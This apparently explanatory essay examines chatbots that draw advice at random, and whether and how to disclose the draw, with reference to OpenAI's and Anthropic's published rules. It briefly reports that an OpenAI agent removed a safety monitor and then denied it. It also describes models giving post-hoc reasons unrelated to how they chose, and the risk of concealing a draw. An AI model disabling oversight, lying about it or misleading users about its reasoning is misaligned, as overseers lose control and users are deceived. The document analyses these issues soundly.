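Models that choose an option without outside software also give doubtful reasons for it. *Do Language Models Mix?* examined some replies closely, and most of these worked out a correct mix and then argued for a single action. The reason given depended on the action chosen. When the models played Column, replies that chose the action with the larger share of the mix cited that share, while replies that chose the other action broke the tie by comparing the players' joint earnings.

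The models may have picked an action and then found a criterion to fit it, or they may have started from different criteria and reached different actions. The replies don't show which happened. Either way, a user who saw only one reply would get a tidy argument and no sign that the same model also produces arguments for the opposite choice.

The order of the options had a clearer effect. With the smallest prize, where the payoffs gave Row no reason to prefer either action, Qwen3.8, Nemotron and Gemma 4 almost always chose the first one listed. An accurate explanation of those choices would have to mention the order. The close reading covered only games with larger prizes, so it doesn't show how many of these replies mentioned the order.

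Users may also have trouble checking an explanation against the model's reasoning, because the companies behind the three commercial models in the study return only summaries of it. Asking the model what it did is not always reliable either. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

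In a deliberate lottery, if the prompt gives the model only the drawn answer, the model has no record of the draw. If the user then asks "why did you recommend that?", any cause the model gives will be a guess. The developer should therefore state in the prompt that software drew the answer, and tell the model to say so if the user asks. Better still, the software could attach the notice itself, so that the user doesn't depend on the model to disclose it.

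### What disclosure costs

Disclosure answers the argument directly. A user who knows about the draw won't conclude that the chatbot's reasons favored the job.

Disclosure also makes a reply longer. The notice "I chose at random among three reasonable answers to this question, and some other people will get a different one" is 20 words long. Adding it would make "my favorite color is red" five times as long, but would lengthen a 200-word reply about the job, where disclosure matters most, by only 10%.

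A developer could leave out even those words by mentioning the lottery once, in the terms of service or on a help page, but few users would connect that with the advice in front of them. OpenAI faced a similar choice over professional advice. ChatGPT carries a general reminder to check important facts, but under the 2025 edition, the model should also include a short disclaimer in its reply on medical, legal or financial topics.

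The notice needs careful wording because "There was a 50% chance of this answer" sounds like "I'm 50% sure of this answer", though the two are unrelated. The chatbot could be nearly certain that all three answers are reasonable and still draw one of them only 10% of the time. It would also be false to say the answers had "an equal chance" when their probabilities were 50%, 10% and 40%, though a developer might be tempted to use that phrase because Keren and Teigen's students accepted it far more readily than a coin toss.

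Disclosing the draw will probably reduce trust in the recommendation, and it should, because the job applicant was wrong to be 80% confident. The disclosure becomes harmful if she also stops trusting the chatbot's facts, such as what it told her about tax on the new salary. The notice should therefore make clear which part of the reply came from the draw. People may also dislike the procedure itself, as they did when a doctor tossed a coin to choose a cancer patient's treatment. But a developer who hides the draw for that reason is relying on the user not to find out.

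If the software makes a new draw each time, a user who asks twice may notice that the answer changes. Drawing once per user is more consistent but gives that user no reason to suspect a lottery, so disclosure is more important in that case.

### Disclosure can remove the cycle

The developer measured people's preferences by showing them answers without a notice that the answer was drawn at random. A recommendation with that notice is a different response, and people may rank it differently.

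In the lending example, A recommends against the loan, B lays out considerations on both sides, and A beats B by 70 to 30. Suppose people who know A was drawn at random find it less useful, and more than 20% of the population switches from preferring A to preferring B. B then beats A. B already beats C by 75 to 25, and telling people that C was drawn at random is unlikely to help C. B is now the Condorcet winner, so the chatbot should always give B and has no lottery to disclose.

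A smaller shift would preserve the cycle but change the probabilities. If A with its notice beat B by only 60 to 40, and the other margins stayed the same, the lottery would be about 62% A, 12% B and 25% C. A developer who plans to disclose the draw should therefore measure preferences between answers that include the notice. Otherwise the published probabilities will be based on answers without it, which users never see.

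### Would describing the disagreement serve the user better?

If a chatbot picks its advice about a job offer at random and admits that other answers are reasonable, the user will usually want to know what they are. The chatbot could explain in a sentence each that accepting makes sense if she mainly wants to earn more, staying makes sense if she values her current colleagues, and asking for more time makes sense if she hasn't seen the contract. She knows which of these applies to her, so she can choose on that basis instead of relying on the random draw.

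Such a reply also makes it easier to notice reasons specific to the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who plans to quit their job the next day asks for help writing a resignation letter. The recommended reply first points out that the user had made saving for a home a priority, and that quitting without another income could delay that. If the chatbot has a reason like this, it shouldn't draw its answer at random.

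Similarly, a student learns more about the poem from two readings and the lines that support each than from one reading labeled the best. But for the color, nobody needs to know how opinion divides between red, blue and green.

A disclosed draw is still useful when someone has considered the options and wants help deciding, as when the applicant has read the arguments on each side and writes "just pick one for me". She might learn something if the result disappoints her. The chatbot should use a real random number and report the first draw, because a model that imagines a coin toss tends to pick the answer it already favored.

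### What OpenAI's published rules imply

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a default rule against misleading users, whether by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth. The model should also be forthright about its actions, especially those a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. These rules don't mention lotteries over answers, so applying them to one requires inference. A model that secretly picked "you should take the job" at random would probably break them, since most people would find that both surprising and consequential, but one that secretly picked "my favorite color is red" at random probably wouldn't.

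Another rule applies when outside software makes the draw and instructs the model which answer to write. Developers may keep their instructions private, but the model must not quietly follow an instruction that materially changes its reply if this would mislead the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the figure in kilometers. By analogy, it should mention that an instruction determined its advice about the job.

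Developers get a large exception when they explicitly tell the model to keep something confidential. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot is allowed to deflect questions about which model it runs on because the company doesn't want customers to know. A developer could apparently have the model conceal a random draw in the same way, although OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

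Several of the rules would keep "you should take the job" out of the lottery. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the recommended reply leaves the decision to the user and offers a helpful question. OpenAI lists a plain "yes" as a violation. If changing jobs is a similar decision, the developer could still choose at random among ways of helping the user think, but not among verdicts. On contested moral questions, the model should generally give context without taking a stance, which also rules out choosing a stance at random. The rule on opinions is more permissive. When a user asks for the model's opinion, the model should present it as subjective, so it could offer a randomly chosen reading of the poem as one interpretation, with evidence from the text.

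The same edition contains something close to a disclosed lottery. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the recommended reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "yes". The joke makes clear that the answer isn't a considered opinion, but it also suggests that the answer could have been "no". That is doubtful, because models randomize poorly without a tool. If the model would answer "yes" to everyone, the reply presents a fixed answer as a random one. This hardly matters in a joke, but it would matter if a developer relied on such replies for neutrality.

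OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that a later update to the document, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by that title, a model that offers to toss a coin should presumably admit it if it can't do so reliably.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October revision, which reorganized the rules around five values, partly to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Drawing an answer is something the system does, so this value also seems to favor disclosing the draw. Another of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose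 and act for themselves, which is a reason to describe the alternatives.

The model may take a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks for one, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively. A chatbot that picked a position on rent caps at random for a user who hadn't asked it to take a side would depart from that default, even if its answers were balanced across all users.

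In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October revision similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual passages may have changed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A recommendation drawn at random is one such case. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the published rules don't guarantee behavior.

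### What Anthropic's approach implies

Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts it with OpenAI's document, describing OpenAI's as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. On that description, whether an honest adviser would secretly draw an answer at random matters more for Claude than whether doing so fits the definition of a lie by omission.

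The answer for the three replies is again an inference, but it is much the same. An honest person might name a color on a whim without explaining how they chose it. If asked about a poem, they would offer a reading and call it the best only if they thought so. If they had tossed a coin to decide whether to advise someone to quit their job, they would tell that person before they resigned.
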